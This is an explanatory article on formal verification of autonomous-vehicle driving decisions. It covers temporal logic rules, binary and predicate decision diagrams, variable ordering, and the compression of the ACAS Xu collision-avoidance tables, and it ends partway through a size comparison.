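# Verifying the Driving Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles with Decision Diagrams and Other Formal Methods

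## The decision layer of an automated vehicle and what it means to verify it

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. One part of that software, called the decision layer or behaviour planner, chooses manoeuvres such as following the car ahead, braking, yielding or changing lane. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, mostly by computer, to establish that a system has a precisely stated property in every case covered by a model of the system. For a decision layer, the property might be that the vehicle never moves into an occupied lane. The outcome is then either a proof or a concrete case in which the vehicle does so. *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, a 2023 review by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, describes how computer scientists developed these methods for digital circuits and computer programs,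 and how control engineers and roboticists later adopted them.

### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes classical driving software as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. A localisation module estimates the position of the ego vehicle, the automated vehicle whose decisions are being examined, relative to a map. Perception detects and classifies the objects around it and estimates their positions and speeds, and prediction forecasts how those objects will move over the next several seconds. Planning then produces a trajectory, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

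The decision layer is part of planning. It picks one manoeuvre from a short list, and a motion planner then computes a smooth, physically feasible path to carry it out. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* (2021) makes this distinction. For example, when the ego vehicle is doing 110 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway and closing on a lorry, the decision layer receives a description of the scene: a slower vehicle ahead, a lane to the left, the length of a gap in that lane, and the speed of a car approaching behind the gap. It returns "change to the left lane" or "stay and slow down". In some designs the output is more specific. The behaviour selector in *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), a survey, returns a path, a position and heading on that path about five seconds ahead, and a desired speed at that point. At 110 km/h, that position would be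 roughly 150 metres ahead.

The decision layer suits formal methods better than perception or control does. It has few possible outputs, and engineers can often reduce its inputs to yes/no conditions ("is the gap long enough?"), whereas perception starts from millions of pixels and control deals with continuous motion.

Some automated vehicles no longer have a separate decision layer. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe this kind of end-to-end learning as becoming a dominant commercial strategy. Such a network contains no explicit rules to check, so the methods described here apply most directly to modular systems, or to a rule-based safety layer around a learned system.

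### States, runs and counterexamples

A toy decision layer for overtaking has three modes: *keep* (stay in lane), *signal* (indicate left and wait) and *change* (move across). The space to the left of the ego vehicle is either *free* or *occupied*. A state assigns a value to every variable in a model. Here, each state pairs one of the three modes with either *free* or *occupied*, so the toy has six states.

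A transition system consists of the starting states and the steps allowed from each state to the next. The toy vehicle starts in *keep*, where it may stay or move to *signal*. From *signal* it moves to *change* if the lane is free and otherwise waits. From *change* it returns to *keep*. Whether the lane is free is part of the environment model, which covers what other road users, sensors and physics may do. For now, we assume it can change freely at every step.

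A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens. In the toy example, the bad thing is being in *change* while the lane is *occupied*. The rule violates this property even though it starts a lane change only when the lane is free. The vehicle goes from (*keep*, *free*) to (*signal*, *free*). The rule then starts the lane change, and in the same step another car pulls alongside, which gives (*change*, *occupied*). A state or sequence of states that violates a property is called a counterexample. An engineer can replay it to see what went wrong.

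The fault here lies partly in the environment model, because real cars do not suddenly appear alongside. The model can instead include a third lane condition, *approaching*, in which a car must spend at least one step before it can be alongside. It then has nine states. Eight are reachable, meaning that some sequence of allowed steps leads to them from a starting state, and the ninth is (*change*, *occupied*). The condition "not in *change* while *occupied*" therefore holds in every reachable state, which makes it an invariant. We can also prove this without listing the states, because the condition holds at the start and no allowed step leads from a state where it holds to one where it fails.

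The proof depends on the assumptions that no car crosses the approach zone within one step and that a lane change takes one step. If the change took two steps, a car could be approaching after the first and alongside after the second, and the counterexample would be possible again.

### Two driving rules in temporal logic

To make a driving rule readable by a computer, engineers write it in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of states. The most common is linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas combine basic propositions ("the lane is occupied") with *and* (∧), *or* (∨), *not* (¬) and *if–then* (→), and with four time operators: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "in the next step" and U for "until". A related language, computation tree logic (CTL), can also specify whether a statement must hold on every possible continuation from a state or on at least one.

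The safety rule for the toy vehicle reads

G ¬(change ∧ occupied)

or, in words, "at no time is the vehicle changing lane while the lane is occupied". A rule about something good happening might be that a vehicle which indicates does in the end change lane:

G (signal → F change)

Computer scientists call properties of this second type liveness properties.

The two rules need different checks. A violation of the safety rule happens at a definite moment, so a computer can compute the reachable states and look for a bad one among them. Only an endless run can violate the liveness rule, because a toy vehicle that has been indicating for an hour may still change lane a second later. In a model with finitely many states, an endless run must return to a state it has already visited, so the computer searches for a reachable loop on which the good event never occurs. The toy model has such a loop,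 in which the vehicle keeps indicating and the lane stays occupied for ever. A road test could not reveal this fault with certainty, since any recording is finite.

The engineers can repair the rule in two ways. They can assume that the lane becomes free again and again, which makes the proof depend on other drivers. Or they can weaken the rule to G (signal → F (change ∨ keep)) and add a timeout, after which the vehicle gives up and stops indicating. The decision layer can satisfy the weaker rule on its own.

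Many traffic rules mix both kinds. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example G(por → (sd U pos)), which means that whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the vehicle slows down until the pedestrian has reached the pavement. A vehicle that speeds up too early breaks this rule at a definite moment. But "until" also requires that the pedestrian eventually reaches the pavement, so if someone stands in the road indefinitely, even a cautious car violates the formula. Formalising a rule often reveals assumptions like this one that the everyday wording leaves unstated.

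LTL expresses only the order of events. Metric temporal logic adds deadlines, such as "slow down and come to a stop within five seconds", and signal temporal logic adds real-valued quantities such as speed. With a deadline, an "eventually" rule becomes a safety property in the technical sense, because a violation can be detected once the deadline has passed.

This technical sense of "safety" differs from the everyday one. "Always stay in lane" is a safety property because it has the form "something never happens", but Mehdipour and colleagues point out that safe driving does not require it, since changing lane is often the right thing to do. A proved safety property may also have little to do with preventing injuries. Most of the papers they reviewed specify only safety properties, mainly avoiding collisions, keeping a minimum distance from the car in front, and staying in the lane or on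 the road.

### What a proof adds to road tests and simulation

The usual argument for going beyond road tests is statistical. The best-known version comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. American drivers in 2013 caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let R be the probability of driving one mile without a fatal failure and C the confidence one wants in the result. The number of failure-free miles needed to show that a vehicle is at least that reliable is

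n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For C = 95% and the human fatality rate, n is 275 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the most favourable case. Estimating a fatality rate of this size to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. More frequent events require far fewer miles, 3.9 million failure-free miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. The human fatality rate has hardly changed since, and the U.S. Department of Transportation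 put it at 1.10 for 2025 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026).

The fleets have grown, however, and the road evidence is now strong for common crashes. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. By its count, its vehicles had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), made its own comparison over about 50 million driverless miles and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police. Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. Its total is close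 to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths over that distance.

Two further limits of mileage matter more for the decision layer. First, a high mileage may cover few different situations. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) points out that each extra mile adds less and less evidence if most of them come from quiet motorways that the vehicle has driven many times before. Second, any change to the code may introduce a new fault, so *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that the count has to start again after each change. This seems too severe, since most updates leave most behaviour alone, and Waymo pools the mileage of many software releases, which is normal practice in vehicle safety research. But mileage alone cannot distinguish a harmless update from a dangerous one, and Waymo approves new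 releases through a separate safety process.

Simulation can stage rare events. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to react. But a simulation covers only the cases that somebody has written or sampled, and the number of possible cases grows very fast with the number of inputs. A decision rule with 40 yes/no inputs has about 1.1 trillion input combinations, which a simulator testing a million per second would cover in 13 days. With 60 inputs, the same simulator would need about 36,500 years. Formal methods avoid this problem by reasoning about large sets of cases at once, and engineers can rerun an automatic proof after every code change.

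A proof does not yield a crash rate, however, so it does not replace road testing, though it can reduce the number of miles needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) considers engineers who are 90% confident, before any road test, that their vehicles are a hundred times safer than human drivers, for instance because a simple safety channel that is easy to verify backs up the learned components. They then need 69 million fatality-free miles, instead of 275 million, to show that their vehicles are as safe as human drivers. The advantage disappears if the safety level to be demonstrated is close to the engineering target, in which case the method requires more miles than RAND's. A proof about the decision layer can justify only part of the 90% confidence, since the rest of the chain can fail too.

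### Three questions

"Is the decision layer safe?" turns out to be at least three questions.

*Is each single decision allowed?* This question does not involve time. For every scene description the decision layer can receive, the manoeuvre it chooses must not be on the list of those forbidden in that scene. The toy vehicle passes because it never starts a lane change when the lane is occupied.

*Can a sequence of decisions lead to harm?* The first version of the toy vehicle fails this check, although every one of its decisions was allowed. The same can happen in traffic. A vehicle begins a lane change into a sufficient gap, a car in the new lane accelerates, and the vehicle correctly decides to turn back, but by then the lorry in the old lane has closed the gap. Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state" for a state from which the ego vehicle cannot avoid a collision. To rule such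 states out, a verifier has to follow the decisions over time, together with a model of the environment.

A proof about a model of the decision layer cannot show that the model matches the car. The real lane change may take longer than the modelled one, the program in the car may differ from the rule that the engineers verified, or perception may report a free lane where there is a motorcycle. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, notes that small errors early in the processing chain can grow as they pass through it, so that a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Even a decision layer that had been proved correct would act on the misread light. Evidence on whether the model matches the car has to come from measurements, road tests and simulation.

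Four families of methods address the questions about single decisions and sequences. Decision diagrams store a decision rule or a set of states as a graph in which identical parts appear only once, which often makes the graph small enough for a computer to check every case. Solvers take a formula that describes a violation and search for values that make it true; if there are none, the violation cannot occur in the model. Theorem provers help a person build a general proof, such as one that holds for all speeds and distances, while the computer checks every step. Reachable-set methods calculate, for each vehicle, a region that contains every position it could occupy over the next few seconds, and test whether the ego vehicle's region stays clear of the others.

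## How a driving rule becomes a decision diagram

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph that computes a yes/no answer from yes/no inputs. Each decision node tests one input and has two branches, one for no and one for yes. A program starts at the top node, follows the branch that matches the value of each input tested, and reads the answer at one of two end points, 0 (no) or 1 (yes). According to Ciardo and Miner's *Research Directions in Decision Diagram Technology*, C. Y. Lee introduced these graphs in 1959, but they had little impact until 1986. That year, Bryant's *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* required every path to test the inputs in the same order and gave efficient algorithms for working with the resulting graphs.

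Consider a rule for moving into the left-hand lane of a motorway. Its inputs are Boolean variables, meaning that each is either true or false:

- s: the car ahead is slow
- g: the front gap in the new lane is sufficient
- r: the rear gap in the new lane is sufficient
- h: the side sensor is healthy

The engineers wrote "change lane if s, g and r are true" and forgot h. The decision layer still receives all four values, so the rule is a function of four inputs:

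f(s, g, r, h) = s ∧ g ∧ r

### From a formula to a graph

The construction splits the function on one variable at a time. For any variable x,

f = (¬x ∧ f₀) ∨ (x ∧ f₁)

where f₀ is f with x set to false and f₁ is f with x set to true. This identity is the Shannon expansion. Splitting the lane-change rule on s gives f₀ = 0, because the vehicle never changes lane behind a fast car, and f₁ = g ∧ r. Splitting g ∧ r on g gives 0 and r, and so on.

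If we split on all four variables in the order s, g, r, h, we get a tree with 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 decision nodes and 16 end points, one for each combination of inputs. Two reduction rules shrink the tree without changing the function:

- Merging: if two nodes test the same variable and their branches lead to the same places, keep only one of them. Equal end points also merge.
- Deletion: if both branches of a node lead to the same place, remove the node and redirect the incoming branches to that place.

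We apply them from the bottom up. Merging reduces the 16 end points to two. Both branches of every h node now lead to the same end point, because h has no influence on the answer, so all eight h nodes disappear. Three of the four r nodes lead to 0 either way and disappear too, as does the g node on the side where s is false. Three decision nodes remain:

| Node | Tests | If false, go to | If true, go to |
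|---|---|---|---|
| A | s | 0 | B |
| B | g | 0 | C |
| C | r | 0 | 1 |

No node tests h. In a reduced diagram, a variable appears exactly when the answer depends on it for at least one combination of the other inputs. An engineer can therefore see that the vehicle will change lane even with a broken side sensor. To check whether this omission allows a forbidden manoeuvre, a program combines the diagram with a second one that describes the forbidden cases.

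The diagram also makes it easy to count the cases in which the rule requires a lane change. Only one path leads to 1, and it skips one variable, h. Each skipped variable doubles the number of cases a path covers, so this path covers 2 of the 16. Bryant's counting algorithm does this for any diagram in time proportional to the diagram's size, even if the number of cases is very large.

### One diagram per function

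Bryant proved that for a fixed variable order, every Boolean function has exactly one reduced diagram, and any other diagram for the function is larger. The proof is by induction on the number of variables that influence the function. If there are none, the function is constant, and its only reduced diagram is a single end point. Otherwise, the top node must test the first variable in the order that influences the function, because a node testing an earlier variable would have two identical branches and the deletion rule would remove it. The top node's branches lead to the diagrams of f₀ and f₁, the functions that result from setting the tested variable to 0 and 1. Both depend on fewer variables, so by the induction hypothesis each has only one reduced diagram, and the whole diagram is therefore unique.

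Engineers can write the same rule in many ways. One might write s ∧ g ∧ r, and another a chain of instructions: if the car ahead is not slow, stay; if either gap is too short, stay; otherwise change lane. Both versions produce the three nodes in the table. If the second engineer had remembered the side sensor, the diagram would have four nodes, and a comparison would show that the two rules differ. Ciardo and Miner explain that a program that keeps all its diagrams in one shared table of nodes can compare two functions in a single step, because equal functions have the same top node.

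Because the reduced diagram is unique, a program can also tell whether a condition can ever occur by checking whether its diagram is just the end point 0. If it is not, the program can find an example of the condition by walking down the diagram, with at most one step per variable. It does not need to search, because every decision node in a reduced diagram has a path to 1.

Deciding whether any combination of inputs makes an ordinary formula true is an NP-complete problem, and every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. Decision diagrams move this difficulty to the construction of the diagram.

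### Combining two diagrams

Nobody builds the full tree for a large rule, because with 60 inputs it would have more than 10¹⁸ nodes. Instead, a program starts with one-node diagrams for the single variables and combines them with *and*, *or* and other operators. Bryant's algorithm for this step is called "apply". It relies on the Shannon expansion, which holds for any operator ∗ between two functions:

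f ∗ g = (¬x ∧ (f₀ ∗ g₀)) ∨ (x ∧ (f₁ ∗ g₁))

The program starts from the two top nodes, picks whichever of their variables comes first in the order, and creates a node for it. It then combines the two false branches into the new node's false branch, and the two true branches into its true branch. If one diagram does not test that variable at this point, the program carries that diagram down both sides unchanged. When it reaches two end points, it computes the result directly. Finally, it reduces the new diagram.

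Suppose the engineers extend the lane-change rule so that the vehicle also changes lane when its own lane ends ahead (e). The new rule is (s ∨ e) ∧ g ∧ r. With the order s, e, g, r, the program has one diagram for s ∨ e and another for g ∧ r, each with two decision nodes and two end points, and combines them with *and*:

1. The variable s comes first, so the program creates an s node.
2. If s is true, s ∨ e is true, and the result is the diagram for g ∧ r.
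3. If s is false, the program creates an e node.
4. If e is false, s ∨ e is false. The result is 0 whatever the gaps are, so the program stops there.
5. If e is true, the program has to combine "true" with g ∧ r again. It did so in step 2 and has stored the result in a table, so it reuses it.

The finished diagram has four decision nodes. Both the s node and the e node point to the same g node, so the gap checks appear only once, whereas a decision tree would have to repeat them.

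Because the program looks up earlier results in the table, it never combines the same pair of nodes twice. The number of combinations is therefore at most the number of nodes in one diagram times the number in the other. In the example, each diagram has 4 nodes, counting end points, so the limit is 4 × 4 = 16, and the program needs only 7.

Bryant gives two functions whose combination has half as many nodes as the product of their diagrams' sizes, so any algorithm needs time at least proportional to that product just to write down the result. In a chain of combinations, the limits multiply. For ten diagrams of 20 nodes each, the limit is 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion nodes. Most calculations stay far below this limit, but some do not, and an intermediate diagram can be much larger than the final one.

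### The order of the variables

The order in which a diagram tests its variables can decide whether it fits into memory. Take a road with n lanes. For each lane i, the variable pᵢ is true if the planned path enters the lane, and oᵢ is true if the lane is occupied. The plan is dangerous if

(p₁ ∧ o₁) ∨ (p₂ ∧ o₂) ∨ … ∨ (pₙ ∧ oₙ)

For n lanes, the diagram has 2n decision nodes with the paired order (p₁, o₁, p₂, o₂ and so on) and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 with the grouped order (all the p variables, then all the o variables). For three lanes, the counts are 6 and 14, and for ten lanes they are 20 and 2,046.

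Bryant explains the difference by imagining a machine that reads the inputs one at a time and stores whatever it needs for the final answer. With the paired order, the machine only has to store, after each lane, whether it has found a conflict, which would settle the answer. With the grouped order, it has to store which lanes the plan enters until the occupancy values arrive, and there are 2ⁿ possible sets of lanes. A diagram's only memory is its current position in the graph, so it needs a separate node for each set.

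The same example shows how a diagram can grow exponentially even though each step stays within the product limit. The condition for one lane has only two decision nodes, but if a program uses the grouped order and adds the lanes one by one with *or*, the diagram roughly doubles in size with each lane.

These figures apply to plans that may enter several lanes, such as a path across a junction. If the function also requires the plan to enter at most one lane, the machine only has to store which lane that is, and the grouped order needs 65 decision nodes for ten lanes. Engineers can therefore make a diagram much smaller by including facts about the driving task in the model.

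Finding the best order is computationally hard, but Bryant reports that people who understand the application can usually choose a good one. His test case was the arithmetic logic unit, the part of a processor that adds and compares numbers. The 64-bit version has 134 inputs, or about 2.2 × 10⁴⁰ input combinations. Bryant put the corresponding bits of the two numbers next to each other in the order, and the largest diagram had 2,897 nodes. Comparing the complete circuit with its specification took 96 minutes on a computer of the early 1980s. The diagrams grew exponentially when he kept the two numbers apart in the order.

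### Distances and speeds as bits

The variables g and r depend on comparing the measured gap with the gap the vehicle needs, and both gaps are numbers. To include numbers in a BDD, engineers divide the range into steps and represent each step with Boolean variables. A speed from 0 to 255 km/h in steps of 1 km/h takes 8 variables in binary encoding, one per bit, and 256 in one-hot encoding, where exactly one variable is true. Gray code is a form of binary encoding in which neighbouring values differ in only one bit. With any encoding, values must be rounded in the safe direction, so a measured gap of 31.7 metres becomes 31, not 32.

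A simple condition can need several nodes. For the condition "speed above 20" on an 8-bit speed, the diagram tests the bits from largest to smallest. If the bit worth 128, 64 or 32 is set, the condition is true. If none of the four highest bits is set, it is false. Otherwise the result depends on the remaining four bits. The diagram has eight decision nodes, one for each bit.

The order of the bits also matters when a condition compares two numbers. For the condition "the measured gap is larger than the required gap", with 8 bits for each gap, a diagram that tests corresponding bits in pairs, starting with the most significant, needs 23 decision nodes. A diagram that tests all the bits of the measured gap first needs 757, because it has to distinguish 256 possible values before it can start comparing.

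### Why multiplication is a problem

Addition and comparison produce small diagrams if the input bits are in a good order, but multiplication does not under any order. Bryant proved that for two n-bit numbers and any order of their 2n input bits, at least one bit of the product needs a diagram with at least 2^(n/8) nodes.

The argument uses the special case in which one factor is a power of two. Multiplying by a power of two only shifts the bits of the other factor, so each output bit is a copy of one of them, and the size of the shift determines which one. If a diagram reads some of these bits before the shift is determined, it needs a different node for each pattern of their values. Bryant showed that for every variable order, there is an output bit for which at least n/8 bits are read this early.

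The proven lower bound is only 256 nodes for 64-bit numbers, but Bryant suspected that the true sizes were far larger, and his measurements support this. With the orders he tried, no output needed more than 5,000 nodes for factors of up to 8 bits, but some needed more than 100,000 above 10 bits. He later proved that the diagram for a single output bit can be exponentially large in every order.

Driving models contain many such products. The distance a car covers is its speed multiplied by the time, and checking whether the time to a collision exceeds some limit means comparing the gap with the closing speed multiplied by that limit. Multiplying by a constant is easy. A model that advances in fixed steps of half a second, for example, only has to halve the speed, which in binary is a shift by one place. When both factors vary, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of bits. A speed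 of up to 200 km/h in steps of 0.1 km/h takes 11 bits, which is already in the range where Bryant's diagrams became impractical. Computers now have far more memory, but because of the exponential growth, this allows only a few more bits.

Engineers can use coarser steps, fix one of the factors, or calculate the product outside the diagram and pass in only the yes/no result. The lane-change rule uses the last option for g and r. A proof about the rule therefore assumes that the code that calculates g and r is correct. That code needs its own verification, for instance with solvers that handle numbers directly.

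### More than two manoeuvres

A decision layer usually has more than two options. A multi-terminal decision diagram (MTBDD) is a BDD whose end points can carry any values, such as manoeuvres or, in models of uncertain traffic, probabilities. For example, a vehicle might keep its speed and lane if the car ahead is not slow, change lane if the car ahead is slow and both gaps are sufficient, and brake in all other cases. The diagram has the same three decision nodes as before and three end points, *keep*, *brake* and *change*. The g and r nodes share the end point *brake*.

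Each manoeuvre can instead have its own BDD, which returns yes if the rule selects that manoeuvre. Ciardo and Miner report that either method can need fewer nodes, depending on the function. With separate diagrams, however, a program may have to evaluate several before one returns yes.

Separate diagrams can also be joined by adding selector variables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) does this for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu has five possible advisories. Four of them have their own diagrams, and two extra variables at the top of the joint diagram select one of the four. The fifth advisory applies when none of the four diagrams returns yes. The same construction would work equally well for a car's manoeuvres.

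*A path planner for autonomous driving on highways* (Claussmann, Carvalho and Schildbach, 2015) describes an early use of a BDD in driving. The motorway planner, designed to imitate human decisions, used the BDD with a tree search and a truth table to select one trajectory from a set of candidates, taking into account collisions, traffic rules and passenger comfort. A separate controller then calculated the steering and braking. In simulations and experiments, the planner ran in real time.

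### Diagrams that test conditions instead of bits

The motorway planner was designed by hand. Software can also compute a controller by working out which actions are safe in every state of a model, and the result is usually a very large table. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) describes a cruise-control example. The state consists of the ego vehicle's speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. For each state, the table lists whether it is safe to decelerate, stay in neutral or accelerate. It has about 300,000 lines and takes up 418 MB.

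As a BDD, the same controller has 1,448 nodes. A computer can handle that many, but a person can hardly understand the diagram because each node tests a single bit of a speed or distance. A decision tree is easier to read because its nodes test whole conditions such as "speed above 20". The standard learning algorithm produced a tree with 987 nodes. When Ashok and colleagues supplied conditions derived from the equations of motion, the tree shrank to 11 nodes without losing any of the safe actions. The smaller tree was clear enough to reveal a bug in the original model.

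Keeping only one safe action per state also produced a tree of three nodes. The resulting controller never crashes, so it could be proved safe, but all it does is slow the car to its minimum speed, which would frustrate drivers behind it.

Trees have a weakness of their own, which is that they repeat identical parts. Predicate decision diagrams, which Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, introduced for controllers, combine the two ideas. Their nodes test conditions, as in a tree, but they follow a fixed order and store identical parts once, as in a BDD. The software builds them in five steps. The decision-node counts for the cruise controller show what each step contributes:

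1. It learns a decision tree from the table (493 nodes).
2. It treats each condition in the tree as a Boolean variable and converts the tree into a multi-terminal BDD. The fixed order makes the diagram larger at first (1,091 nodes).
3. It improves the order by swapping neighbouring variables and keeping arrangements that make the diagram smaller (554 nodes).
4. It removes contradictory paths, such as one on which the speed is above 40 but not above 20. An SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a formula over numbers, can detect these (479 nodes).
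5. It simplifies the diagram further by ignoring states that do not occur in the table (476 nodes).

Chakraborty and colleagues applied this method to 25 controllers and compared the results with decision trees and ordinary bit-level BDDs. Five of the controllers show how much the outcome varies. All sizes are numbers of decision nodes:

| Controller | States in the table | Bit-level BDD | Decision tree | Predicate diagram |
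|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 2,115 | 493 | 476 |
| Temperature control, ten rooms | 26,244 | 1,102 | 8,648 | 344 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 3,348 | 3,169 | 3,158 |
| Block-stacking puzzle | 76,741 | 39,436 | 2,490 | 3,635 |
| Mutual-exclusion protocol | 303,427 | 59,217 | 85,685 | 72,192 |

Their main measure is how far the predicate diagrams close the gap between the sizes of bit-level BDDs and trees:

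(BDD size − predicate diagram size) / (BDD size − tree size)

The average is 88%, which leaves out three controllers for which the predicate diagram was smaller than both alternatives. Over all 25, the predicate diagrams were on average 77% smaller than the BDDs and 16% smaller than the trees. The 16% figure depends heavily on the ten-room controller, whose tree was 25 times as large as its predicate diagram. Without that controller, the predicate diagrams were only about 4% smaller than the trees. The predicate diagram was smaller than the tree in eight cases, the same size in eight and larger in nine. Sharing identical parts clearly makes the diagrams smaller for some controllers, but it saved only 17 nodes for the cruise controller. The conditions from the equations of motion reduced that controller's size far more, since a tree with 11 nodes contains only five tests.

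Small differences between BDD sizes mean little. For a table with the same 295,615 states, *dtControl* (2020) reports 1,815 nodes while Chakraborty and colleagues report 2,115, partly because the two papers count nodes differently. *SOS* (2019) reports between 3,470 and 4,742 nodes from repeated constructions of the BDD for one cruise-control strategy.

Predicate diagrams also lose part of what makes BDDs useful for verification. Two reduced diagrams can look different and still represent the same function, because the reduction rules ignore how conditions on numbers relate to one another. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (2026) gives a minimal example, in which one diagram tests whether x = x and the other whether y = y. Both conditions are always true, so the diagrams always give the same answer, but no reduction rule turns one into the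 other. Proving that two such diagrams are equivalent requires reasoning about the numbers, typically with a solver.

The last of the five construction steps, simplification, needs care in a vehicle. The table covers only the states for which the controller was computed, and simplification may assign the other states whichever actions make the diagram smallest. If a real car enters one of these uncovered states, perhaps because the car in front brakes harder than the model allows, the diagram will still return an action, but that action is not guaranteed to be safe.

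## Checking every single decision against forbidden cases

Once engineers have a driving rule as a diagram, a program can check it against forbidden cases. The check uses three diagrams: the rule itself, the situation in which a requirement applies, and the outcome that the requirement demands. The program combines them into

rule ∧ situation ∧ ¬outcome

The result contains every case in which the situation occurs and the rule fails to produce the outcome. If the result is just the end point 0, no such case exists, which proves that the rule meets the requirement. Otherwise, every path to 1 gives a counterexample.

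### The forgotten side sensor

The lane-change rule s ∧ g ∧ r ignores h, the health of the side sensor. To test the requirement "never change lane with a failed side sensor", we add a variable c that is true when the vehicle changes lane. The rule becomes c ↔ (s ∧ g ∧ r), where ↔ means "exactly when". The situation is ¬h and the outcome is ¬c, so the program calculates

(c ↔ (s ∧ g ∧ r)) ∧ ¬h ∧ c = s ∧ g ∧ r ∧ ¬h ∧ c

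This diagram has one path to 1, in which the car ahead is slow, both gaps are sufficient, the side sensor has failed, and the vehicle still changes lane. After the engineers add h to the rule, c can be true only if h is true. The situation requires h to be false, so the result is 0.

An empty result can also mislead. If engineers ask about speeds above 130 km/h but the model only covers speeds up to 120 km/h, the result is empty for every rule. A program should therefore first confirm that the situation contains at least one state of the model.

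### Cases with no action, or with two

A diagram with manoeuvres at its end points always returns exactly one manoeuvre. Engineers who keep a separate diagram for each manoeuvre have to check this. Suppose they have just repaired the lane-change rule and now have

- keep = ¬s
- change = s ∧ g ∧ r ∧ h
- brake = s ∧ ¬(g ∧ r)

The cases without any action are ¬(keep ∨ change ∨ brake), which simplifies to s ∧ g ∧ r ∧ ¬h, the same case as before. The vehicle no longer changes lane with a failed sensor, but now it has no instruction because nobody updated the braking rule.

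An engineer might fix this by making the vehicle brake whenever the sensor has failed, so that brake = (s ∧ ¬(g ∧ r)) ∨ ¬h. Every case then has an action. To find conflicts, the program combines each pair of manoeuvres with *and*. Combining keep and brake gives ¬s ∧ ¬h, which covers 4 of the 16 cases. In these cases the road is open and the side sensor is broken, and the rules require the vehicle both to keep its speed and to brake. The rule brake = s ∧ ¬(g ∧ r ∧ h) passes both checks.

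A binary encoding of a numeric variable usually has spare codes. Four bits have 16 patterns, so a variable with 10 values leaves 6 unused. The search for missing actions has to exclude these codes, or it will report gaps for values that cannot occur.

### A collision-avoidance system in five diagrams

The fullest published use of these checks on a real decision rule concerns aircraft. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, a 2026 study by Boniol, Brunel and colleagues in Toulouse, converts the horizontal part of ACAS Xu into binary decision diagrams. ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft, the "ownship", on how to avoid another aircraft, the "intruder". The five advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

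Six numbers describe an encounter: the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation, the distance between them, the direction of the intruder, its relative heading, and the two speeds. The grid has 10, 41, 39, 39, 12 and 12 values for these, which gives 89,799,840 states. For each state, a table stores the expected cost of each advisory, which the designers computed beforehand from a probabilistic model of encounters. The system looks up the nearest grid state and picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost. It has five tables, one for each previous advisory, with a total of about 449 million states.

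Boniol and colleagues encoded the six numbers in Gray code, using 4, 6, 6, 6, 4 and 4 bits, for a total of 30. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so Gray code lets the diagram share more of its parts. Each state becomes a conjunction of 30 conditions that is true only for that state. The program reads the table in chunks and uses *or* to join all the states with the same advisory, which gives one diagram per advisory.

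The order of the bits affected the size of the diagram here too. For the table that applies after a strong right turn, placing the bits one quantity after another gave 902,180 nodes, and automatic reordering reduced this to 483,638. The new order starts with the most significant bits of the distance, angles and speeds, and ends with the bits for vertical separation. Boniol and colleagues conclude that vertical separation has little influence on the advisory, but its position in the order does not show this, since a variable at the bottom of a diagram can still decide the answer. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, found that the region with strong turns shrinks as the time to loss of vertical separation grows.

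The completeness and conflict checks confirmed that every state in the tables has exactly one advisory. The researchers could therefore drop the largest of the five diagrams and apply its advisory whenever the other four return no. However, only about 8% of the 2³⁰ bit patterns correspond to a state, and the four remaining diagrams return no for all the rest. After a strong right turn, the dropped advisory is weak left, so a corrupted or out-of-range input would produce a weak left turn. The surrounding program has to reject such inputs first.

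### Size and speed

The researchers turned the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and compared the output with every entry of the tables. The compiled code takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, while the original takes up 944 MB.

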